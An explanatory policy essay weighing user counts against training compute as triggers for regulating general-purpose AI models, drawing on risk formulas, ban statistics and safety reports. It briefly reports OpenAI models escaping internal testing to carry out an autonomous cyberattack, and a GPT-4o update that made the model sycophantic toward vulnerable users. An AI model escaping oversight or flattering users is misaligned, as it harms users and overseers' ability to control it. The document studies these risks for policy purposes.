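# The number of users of a general-purpose AI model as a regulatory trigger

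## What a user-count trigger is and how to judge one

A user-count trigger is a legal rule that gives a company extra duties once a stated number of people or organisations use its AI model or service. EU, Chinese, Korean and Californian law already use user counts in some form. The rationale is that the more people use something, the more people it can harm. This is less obviously true of general-purpose AI, because some of the harms that worry lawmakers most can occur with few users.

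Lawmakers cannot impose heavy duties on every model, so they need a measurable sign, such as the number of users, of which models deserve attention. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skilled people, and so does checking someone else's tests. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before the EU gained the power to demand access to the most advanced ones.

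A trigger is a measurable condition that, once met, places legal duties on a provider, the company that makes a model or AI service available. Other fields have used triggers for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group, gives the example of US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face closer supervision than smaller banks. Assets are a proxy for the damage that a bank's failure would do, which is harder to measure. The report points out two built-in faults of such proxies. Risk rises gradually, but a threshold takes effect at a single point, and people tend to choose proxies that they can count.

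For AI, the same work sorts candidate triggers into four groups: facts about the company, such as its headcount; the cost of building the model; the model's own test results; and its impact on the world. User counts belong to the last group. It advises drafters to start from what the law is meant to achieve, then pick the group that fits, and only then consider practicalities.

### Models and the products built on them

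A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a small model with one billion parameters, so the class is very wide. All providers of these models must produce some paperwork, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The expensive duties (safety evaluations, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity) apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable or most widely used models.

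A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before a person can use it. According to *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, it becomes an AI system only when such parts are added. In practice, the two have been hard to distinguish. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definitions. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as the model plus everything around it.

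One of their cases shows why the difference between a model and a product matters to a drafter. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but these didn't change the model, in which the data may well have remained embedded.

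A user count can likewise measure the wrong thing, because people use products, while the EU's duties attach to models. One product can run on several models, and one model can be built into hundreds of products from companies unknown to its developer. A law therefore has to specify whether it counts the users of a product, such as ChatGPT, or the users of a model.

### Four risks

Whether a user count is a good proxy depends on what it is a proxy for, and four kinds of risk need separate treatment.

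Accident risk is the risk of unintended harm from a model's errors or biases in ordinary use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a chat assistant that gets facts about climate change wrong. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

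Misalignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and causes harm through its own actions. In July 2026, the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the attack as a case of models escaping internal testing.

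A model can also be stolen before deployment. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. An intruder who copies them from the developer's servers before release can run the model with none of the safeguards the developer had planned. Shah and colleagues treat theft as one route to misuse, which makes sense for engineers who have to prevent both. Theft needs its own category when judging a user count, because the model has no customers when it is stolen.

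Other classifications group harms differently, and one of them can be confusing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put unreliable answers and loss of control together under "malfunctions", although the number of users might matter a great deal for unreliable answers and hardly at all for loss of control. They also use "systemic risks" only for effects such as job losses, but the phrase has a different meaning in EU law. A trigger on one model cannot address harms that come from AI in general rather than from any particular model. Röttger and colleagues leave labour-market disruption out of their study for that reason.

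### The claim and the ratings behind it

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most direct statement on how user numbers relate to these risks, in three sentences near the end of *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper about a different trigger. They expect a model with more users to carry a higher risk of accidents. They think the same holds "to some extent" for misuse, because a larger user base is more likely to include someone with bad intentions. They add that the number of users may not correlate with misalignment, or with risks that arise before deployment, such as theft, and that it is hard to estimate before deployment and even harder before development.

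Heim and Koessler make this judgement by comparing two models that differ only in their number of users. Regulators never get that comparison. In the market, popular models also tend to be more capable, and Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to be used more widely. A raw user count could therefore pick up some misalignment risk because it picks up capable models. But it would do so indirectly and only after a model had gained users, and a drafter who wants to catch capable models has better ways to do it.

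The main alternative to a user count is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts because they budget for it. The EU treats a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as having systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise.

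Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible metrics on seven features. Their ratings for the two that matter here are these:

| Feature | Number of users | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | High for some risks, low for others | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | High |
| Measurable before development and deployment | Sometimes before deployment, not before development | Yes |
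| Externally verifiable | Medium | High |
| Correlation with cost | Medium | High |
| Frequency of updates required | High | Medium |

Correlation with risk matters most. Compute is rated only medium because its link to risk depends on three imperfect predictions. Compute predicts how low a model's error falls in training, that error predicts what the model can do, and what the model can do predicts the risk. The split rating for users should not be averaged into another medium because, if the rating is right, a drafter who cares only about accidents should prefer the user count to compute, and a drafter who cares about stolen weights should ignore the user count.

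The "high" rating for ease of measurement looks generous. A company with its own chat app can count its users from its account records. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers often do not know how others use their models, especially open-weight models, which anyone may download and run without the developer knowing. A similar problem arises with models sold through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests, because one customer may serve a great many people whom the developer cannot see.

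Difficulty of circumvention concerns whether a company can push the number down without pushing the risk down. For compute, the argument in 2024 was that a developer who trains with less gets a weaker model. That has aged badly. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities from below the compute threshold, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained;
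- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending more computation when the model answers.

Bengio and colleagues also find that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Heim and Koessler give no argument for their "high" rating for user counts. A provider that reduces its number of users presumably loses revenue and probably also removes some of the accident risk. The obvious way to evade a limit would be to split one service into several, and how well that works depends on what the law counts.

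The user count is the weaker metric on timing. Some duties make sense only if the company knows early that it must meet them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of rules on how a developer handles its training data, which are no use if the developer learns only after release that they apply. Companies also need time to prepare. A provider that adds a new model to an app with a known audience can make a fair guess at the number of users in advance, which may be what "sometimes" refers to.

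A trigger is externally verifiable if someone other than the company can check the figure. This matters because firms that decide for themselves whether a law covers them tend to decide that it does not, as happened under an earlier New York law on AI, according to research cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Compute is rated "high" because the owners of data centres could confirm how much a customer used, though so far this is only a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all relied on figures the developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. A new order revoked one of the three regimes, US Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. In current practice, therefore, compute's advantage over user counts on this criterion is smaller than the ratings suggest.

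A trigger that correlates with cost is fairer to small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 calculations cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a compute threshold spares anyone who cannot pay such sums. User numbers correlate less closely with spending. A small company can put a cheap model into a free app that becomes popular, and then face duties meant for much larger companies.

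A high rating in the last row is a drawback because it means someone must keep revising the rule. Compute thresholds need revision because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation. The paper doesn't explain why user thresholds would need it, but growth in adoption would be enough. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by the time Bengio and colleagues wrote, and AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. A user threshold that covers only a few very large services one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later.

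Heim and Koessler call their table a "first-pass ranking" and the discussion around it "preliminary". They say that many of the points need empirical work, and they report no data for the row on users. The table is an informed guess by two specialists. Since they made it, legislators have written user counts into AI rules and models have caused documented harm, so we can now check the guess against events.

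### A first filter or the final duty

The same trigger can be sensible or foolish depending on what follows when a company crosses it. Some triggers are a first filter, which selects cases for a closer look. Under US rules on contaminated land, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency begins a fuller study of the ecological risk when the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level. Other triggers fix the final duty. A children's product breaks US law if the lead in an accessible part exceeds 100 parts per million, whatever further study might show.

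Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that cruder proxies should trigger lighter, more reversible duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The EU's compute rule comes close to this. A provider whose model reaches 10^25 calculations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission explains that the extra duties end if it accepts this argument. Otherwise, they apply from when the model met the threshold.

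Heim and Koessler reject user numbers as a first filter, at least before deployment, because a first filter has to be applied early and with little effort. They would add a user count to a compute threshold so that the law covers the most widely used models. Their objection has less force for duties that can only begin after release, such as reporting incidents or monitoring the answers a service gives its users for bias, because a user count may still be available in time for those.

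For a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one. The regulator can clear a harmless model after a closer look, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no closer look unless the regulator can also pick models by hand. The European Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Where no such power exists, the models a trigger misses matter most, and a user count is lowest for a model that has not yet been released outside the company that built it.

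## Check whether accident risk grows with the number of users

Accidents are the risk for which a user count has the strongest case. The expected number of accidents in a month follows from a short formula:

expected incidents = users × uses per user × failures per use

Incidents range from a silly answer to a death, so the expected harm is the number of incidents multiplied by their average severity. If a model fails in several ways, a regulator would calculate the expected harm for each kind of failure and add up the results.

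Heim and Koessler assume that the other factors stay fixed, in which case doubling the number of users doubles the number of incidents. The two invented models below show how much the other factors can matter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Uses per user each month | 100 | 100 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10 million uses | 1 in 10,000 uses |
| Expected incidents each month | 1,000 | 10,000 |

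Model A has a hundred times as many users as Model B, but Model B causes ten times as many incidents because it fails a thousand times as often per user. A rule with a threshold of 10 million users would cover Model A and leave out Model B.

A user count therefore ranks models roughly correctly by the harm they do only if failure rates and severity vary less between models than user numbers do. User numbers can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026, while a new app may have a few thousand users. User numbers differ far less among the few very large services, so the failure rate could easily determine which of them does the most harm.

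### How much failure rates vary

A failure rate per use has to come from ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with the model, gives one such estimate. The company took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. Without counting the effect of other safeguards around the model, it estimated that about 0.056% of the new replies, or one in 1,800, might break its rule against harassment. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

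The result also depends on what counts as one "use". On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply, so each reply has more chances to contain an error.

The best material in OpenAI's reports on differences between models concerns mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for the August and October 2025 versions of the same chat model. On a set of difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable replies fell from about 75% in the August version to 6% in the October version, a factor of 13. On harassment, the share fell only from 32% to 26%.

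These tests exaggerate the difference, because OpenAI built them from cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in live traffic, the October update reduced unwanted replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, a factor of about three. OpenAI reported a smaller effect from the earlier switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, with poor replies in mental-health emergencies falling by more than 25%.

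A threefold drop in the failure rate is enough to make the user count a misleading measure of how one service's risk changes over time. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026. If the lower failure rate held and people used the service as before, the number of bad replies in such conversations fell by about 60% while the number of users rose by about an eighth.

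It matters much less when a regulator compares a giant service with a small one, because even a factor of 13 is tiny next to a factor of 100,000. But all these figures come from one large company that employs people to find such faults. A small firm that puts an untested open-weight model into a companionship app might do far worse, which would make Model B more realistic.

### What OpenAI's mental-health figures measure

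In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show different signs of serious distress in a given week. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* applied one of these shares to the 800 million weekly users the company had announced that month. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, so the table covers both user counts.

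| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added to get a total. The last column is accurate only if the shares have stayed the same. OpenAI's February 2026 update contains no new shares, and an April article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), still used the October figures.

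The numbers are large, but they measure how many people in a fragile state talk to the model, not how many the model harmed. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many distressed users. Most of them would presumably have been in distress without ChatGPT. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, could not exist without the product, but OpenAI's estimate does not establish how many attached users are worse off for it.

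False alarms may also distort OpenAI's estimates. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find enough of the real cases, but when a condition is rare, they can outnumber the real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would produce a rate of 0.1%, higher than OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, even if no users were ill. OpenAI does not give its error rate per user, and it says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

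To estimate harm from exposure, we would need to know how often the model replied badly to these people and how often a bad reply made things worse. OpenAI's tests do not provide the first rate, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time, but the figure seems to come from a test in which the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying 1.2 million people by 9% would give 108,000 a week, but this would not be a sound estimate of how many users were badly handled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

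The second number is how often a bad reply made things worse. Courts are now being asked whether this happened in particular cases. In August 2025, a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI reported that by February 2026 a court had joined a number of mental-health cases into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Even if the plaintiffs win, the lawsuits will not yield a rate of harm per user.

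The figures support the part of the formula that links the number of distressed users to the total number of users. If distress is spread through the whole population, the two should grow roughly in step. How much harm follows depends on the model's replies, which a company can change with one update.

### Small biases and many users

Some harm from wide use involves no incident, and Röttger and colleagues base their case for a user criterion on this kind of harm. They argue that a chat assistant influences what information its users see and how it is framed. A slight slant that is trivial in one answer can gradually change what a society believes when it is repeated across millions of users.

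Röttger and colleagues give several examples. A model that argues against AI regulation whenever asked about it could sway some of its users. A model that uses gender stereotypes in its stories could reinforce them. A model that mainly reflects US customs could make other cultures more alike and serve less represented groups worse.

Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, and a model trained with little compute but used by many people may do more of this harm than the most capable model in the world with few users. A compute threshold would miss the widely used model. Röttger and colleagues accept that such harm is less severe than what people fear from the most capable models, and that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They consider the harm from bias "almost certainly" under way already, but they infer this from how many people use these models and have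 not measured it.

Harm to public opinion does not add up across users the way accidents do. Random errors cancel out across users, so only a consistent slant adds up. The harm also depends on the share of a population that the model reaches, not just on the number of people. Five million users would be most of the population of Denmark but well under 1% of India's. A user count that suits accidents may therefore be the wrong measure for public opinion.

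*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's mind. They involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

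GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 had large effects, moving opinion by between 8.6 and 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and version. Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Two further results bear on the argument about wide use. First, the researchers took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a GPT-4o version from August 2024. This supports the view that influence does not depend on frontier capability. Second, the researchers checked 466,769 claims the models made and found that the methods that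 made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, whereas the worry about bias is that a model shifts opinion without being told to, while answering questions about something else. The experiments show that a chatbot can change political views and that part of the change lasts. An unintended slant probably has a much smaller effect per conversation, but people have many conversations, and the experiments don't show whether this makes up for the smaller effect.

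Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the influence of AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasters' joint predictions moved towards the answers AI models gave, but both were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was too small to tell apart from zero.

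This is weak reassurance because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models tested, so they have little reason to copy the models. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may be easier to influence.

### One fault that reaches everyone at once

The formula for accidents gives an average, which doesn't show how harm is spread over time. Suppose that each update to a model has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that harms one user in 1,000. If 100 million people use a single model, 99 updates out of 100 harm nobody and one harms 100,000 people. If the same people are spread evenly over 100 unrelated models, each round of updates produces one faulty model and harms 1,000 people on average. The average is the same in both cases, but crisis services can cope more easily with about 1,000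 people each round than with 100,000 at once.

OpenAI came close to an accident of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, which it supplied.

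OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it had reached everyone by the next day. At the time, ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

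OpenAI explains that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it, but their approval was no safeguard against sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to please users. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial, and later called that the wrong decision.

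More generally, small trials can miss rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, a company needs to observe about 30 million uses. At 100 uses per person each month, that means observing 300,000 people for a month. OpenAI acknowledges that its trials before the release of GPT-5.1 could give only very uncertain estimates of bad replies in sensitive situations, because such replies are rare and the trials were small. Some faults in a popular model will therefore be found only once it is in general use, when they already affect many people.

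Wide use can also make faults easier to find and fix. Some of GPT-4o's half a billion users noticed within days that it had changed, and OpenAI could undo the fault for all of them. A similar fault in an obscure model might go unnoticed for months. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the April update harmed, so the case shows how far and fast a fault can spread but not how much damage it did.

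Spreading users over many models reduces the danger only if the models do not share faults. The theory goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result. A shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, but all of them then make the same mistakes, and society can end up worse off than with a variety of less accurate judges.

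There is some evidence that rival language models share errors. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known answers and compared their errors. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell exactly together. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

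The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more than chance predicts because some questions are easy and others hard. Spiro's measure has a related problem. It subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability the model gave. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even though they shared no bias beyond their ignorance.

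A user threshold normally applies to one model or service at a time. If three rival models each have 50 million users and share the same political slant, their combined effect on public opinion resembles that of one model with 150 million users, but a threshold of 100 million would miss all three. The evidence is not yet good enough to say how common such shared slants are.

### A hospital tool with few users

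Critics of user counts can object that the setting in which a model is used matters more than the number of users. Suppose 2,000 hospital doctors each use a tool 500 times a month to check drug doses. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, it makes 100 errors a month, and if one error in ten injures a patient, it causes ten injuries. Model A, with its 100 million users, has 1,000 incidents a month, but if only one in 1,000 of them injures anybody, it causes one injury. These numbers are also invented, but they are plausible. A count of users also leaves out the patients, who are the people at risk in this example.

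Röttger and colleagues do not answer this objection. They mention that a model may pose systemic risk because of where people use it, such as in healthcare, infrastructure or finance, but they leave that outside the scope of their study. Their case for counting users therefore covers widespread bias and includes little about rare, severe accidents.

A regulator could use the setting as the trigger instead. Heim and Koessler include "applications" among their eleven metrics and rate its correlation with risk, like that of the number of users, as high for some risks and low for others. They also expect it to need less frequent updating. But a general-purpose model has no particular setting, and it often makes little sense to ask about its applications before a developer has built it.

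A law can address the hospital tool more directly by regulating the tool itself. The EU AI Act already has separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, which apply whether a product has 200 users or 2 million. These rules do not cover everyday conversations in which a general chatbot gives poor advice or a slanted answer. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how much harm those conversations could cause.

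A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is used in many serious settings, whether or not its provider intended it. OpenAI lists navigating complex healthcare systems among ChatGPT's uses, and after the GPT-4o episode it wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people relied on the service for deeply personal advice.

This reply leaves a gap when the hospital tool runs on a little-used general-purpose model and the fault lies in the model. The tool's supplier can test for the fault but may be unable to repair it. The model's developer could repair it, but a user threshold would not require the developer to do so.

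## Check whether misuse risk grows with the number of users

Heim and Koessler link misuse to the number of users only "to some extent". Their reason for the link doesn't explain why they qualify it. The qualification makes sense, though, once we separate how often misuse happens from whether it happens at all.

Let q be the chance that a given user misuses the model in a given year, and N the number of users. Then:

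expected number of misuses = qN

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The second formula starts from the opposite case. The chance that one user does not misuse the model is 1 − q, so the chance that none of the N users does is (1 − q)^N. Subtracting this from 1 leaves the chance that at least one does. If q is one in a million, the results are:

| Users | Expected misuses a year | Chance of at least one |
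|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically 100% |

A service with 10,000 users will probably have no misuse in a year, but if it grows to 1 million users, it will probably have some. Growing from 10 million to 100 million users multiplies the number of misuses by ten, but the service was already almost certain to have at least one.

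The expected number of misuses is the right measure when each one adds a moderate amount of harm, as with fraud or harassment. The chance of at least one misuse matters more when a single case would be a disaster. That chance passes 95% at about 3/q users, which is 3 million in this example. Above that size, models with different user counts have nearly the same chance of a disaster.

Where the curve flattens depends on how rare the misuse is. If only one user in a billion would attempt and achieve it, the chance of at least one case is 1% at 10 million users, 10% at 100 million and 63% at 1 billion. Risk would then rise noticeably with the number of users even among the largest services. Nobody has a good estimate of how rare the worst kinds of misuse are, so a drafter can't tell whether a threshold of 10 million users, for example, falls on the steep or the flat part of the curve.

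Both calculations use one fixed q, and the second also assumes that users act independently. But a published way around a model's safeguards raises q for all users at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that someone publishes one. If someone does, two users in a million misuse the model that year; otherwise, nobody does. At 100 million users, the expected number of misuses is still 100 a year, but the chance of at least one is only 50%, and adding users doesn't raise it.

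A determined attacker presumably picks the model that helps most or refuses least, so attackers are not spread across models in proportion to popularity, and a little-used model may have a much higher q than a famous one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation, in which case the user count for any one model relates to only part of the operation.

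Neither formula includes severity. As with accidents, a user count ranks models correctly only if the other factors vary less than user numbers do, which is unlikely for misuse. One scam email may cost its victim a few hundred dollars, while a successful attack on a hospital network could kill people. How much harm a malicious user can do depends on the model's safeguards and its capability, meaning what it adds to what that person could do without it. Two models with the same number of users can differ widely in both.

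### What bans and threat reports measure

If common misuse grows with the number of users, the growth should be visible in the number of accounts that companies ban. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes this number for every half-year:

| Period | Banned accounts | Rules named as grounds for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
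| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |

These figures don't track the number of users. Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, but Claude probably didn't lose a third of its users. A year later, bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Claude's growth may account for part of that rise, but Anthropic doesn't report the number of users alongside the bans, so nobody can calculate bans per user from these figures.

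One problem is that the category changed. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where Claude is available. Someone who writes harmless code from an unsupported country can therefore appear in the same total as a fraudster. But the largest jump came in the first half of 2026, when the wording stayed the same, so the added grounds alone do not explain it. Anthropic may have enforced the added rules more strictly, but it does not break the total down by type of breach.

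The other difficulty is that a company can ban only the misusers it finds. The number of bans is roughly:

bans = N × [q × d + (1 − q) × f]

Here d is the share of misusers the company detects, and f is the share of other users it bans by mistake or for unrelated reasons. Suppose a service has 10 million users and one in 1,000 misuses it, so it has 10,000 misusers. If the company detects 20% of them, it bans 2,000. If a better detector finds 80%, it bans 8,000, although neither the number of users nor their behaviour has changed.

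Detection effort can vary this much because companies choose how to look. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes enforcement based on both the company's own detection systems and reports from users. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-exploitation reports. About five in six came from matching uploaded files against a list of known abuse material, which cannot detect new material. A separate classifier found 2,018 cases of material that was not on the list. Without the classifier, Anthropic would have reported fewer cases even though the amount of abuse was the same.

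Mistaken bans also affect the total. Anthropic (2025) received 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4%. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11%. Between 3% and 4% of bans led to an appeal in each period, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of successful appeals is not the error rate for all bans. The increase suggests that Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts. One person can also open several accounts after a ban, and each would add to the total if banned.

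OpenAI's threat reports concern rarer and more serious cases. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year. Its more recent reports describe individual cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two clusters of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two more. OpenAI selects the cases and does not say how many it leaves out, so the reports do not show that serious misuse stayed flat while ChatGPT's user base grew past a billion.

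The October cases are more useful as evidence on severity. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. So the operation OpenAI had rated most severe used one cluster of accounts among more than a billion users.

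It is less clear how much the model contributed. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create material for the campaign. They might have done nearly as well without it. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A national user count would therefore have placed them in another country.

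Together, the ban figures and threat reports show that widely used services attract a lot of misuse, as qN predicts, but not that misuse rises in proportion to users. Showing that would require the number of users, a constant definition of misuse and an estimate of how much misuse the company fails to detect.

### Forecasting rare misuse from small tests

Bans and threat reports come after misuse has happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to estimate before release how a model will behave under much heavier use than it gets in testing. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, far too few to reveal the rare failures of a popular model that answers billions a day.

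Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. For each test query, the researchers therefore estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. Even a test that produces no harmful answers is then informative, because some queries were more likely than others to produce one.

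The next step is to estimate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If that probability is written as 10^−k, a smaller k means a more dangerous query. Under the paper's main method, k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries rises tenfold. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method fits this trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

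Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds once in a million tries (k = 6), and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (k = 4). If the exponent k keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 succeeds about once in 460 tries (k ≈ 2.7), and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60 (k ≈ 1.8).

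The chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful answer is then:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one misuse, applied to queries instead of users, with a separate probability for each query. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the overall risk could be high even though no individual query had a high chance of producing a harmful answer.

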